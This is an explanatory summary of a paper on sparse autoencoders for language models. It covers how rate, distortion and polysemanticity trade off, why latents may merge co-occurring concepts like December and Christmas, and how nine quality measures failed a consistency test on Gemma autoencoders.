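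The paper considers the rate, which is the average number of active latents, the distortion, which is the average squared reconstruction error, and the polysemanticity. A latent's polysemanticity score is 1 minus its largest squared cosine similarity with any concept, and the paper averages this score over latents. A latent that matches one concept scores 0, and one that mixes two concepts equally scores 0.5.

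When concepts are either present or absent and each latent matches one concept, the rate and the distortion add up to the average number of concepts present. Each concept present adds 1 to the rate if it has a latent, or 1 to the distortion if the dictionary leaves it out. A latent that represents two concepts can lower this total when both are present, because it reconstructs both but adds only 1 to the rate.

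The paper works out when this is worthwhile for two latents and three concepts. Suppose the concepts are "December", "Christmas" and "recipe", and the dictionary has no latent for "December". Replacing the "Christmas" latent with one for "December and Christmas" lowers the error if Christmas occurs with December more often than without it. If Christmas appears in 5% of texts, and December appears in 60% of those, the joint latent reduces the error by 1 in the 3% of texts that contain both concepts and increases it by 1 in the 2% that contain Christmas without December.

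For two concepts that occur independently, each in 1% of texts, the same replacement would almost always make things worse. So this theory explains why latents might mix concepts that often occur together, such as December and Christmas, but not why they would mix rare, unrelated ones, such as citations and Korean.

The paper uses the theory to test nine common measures of autoencoder quality. Letting an autoencoder use more latents and make larger errors can't raise the lowest polysemanticity it can achieve. The researchers therefore compared pairs of autoencoders for Gemma in which one had a lower rate and a lower distortion than the other, or was lower on one and equal on the other. They counted how often each measure wrongly rated that autoencoder as less polysemantic. A perfect measure would never do this, and a random one would do it half the time.

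No measure clearly passed. For one type of autoencoder, the best measure, which tests how well latents detect named concepts, failed on 35% of the pairs. The accuracy of automated descriptions failed on 89%, and researchers have used these descriptions as one of their main tools for arguing that latents are cleaner than neurons.

However, the theorem is about the best possible autoencoder within each limit, while the test used trained autoencoders. One that uses more latents but reconstructs worse may have trained badly, in which case it could also be more polysemantic. A measure that correctly scored it as more polysemantic would fail the test. The paper describes the result as evidence of a mismatch in current evaluations, not as a definitive measurement of interpretability.
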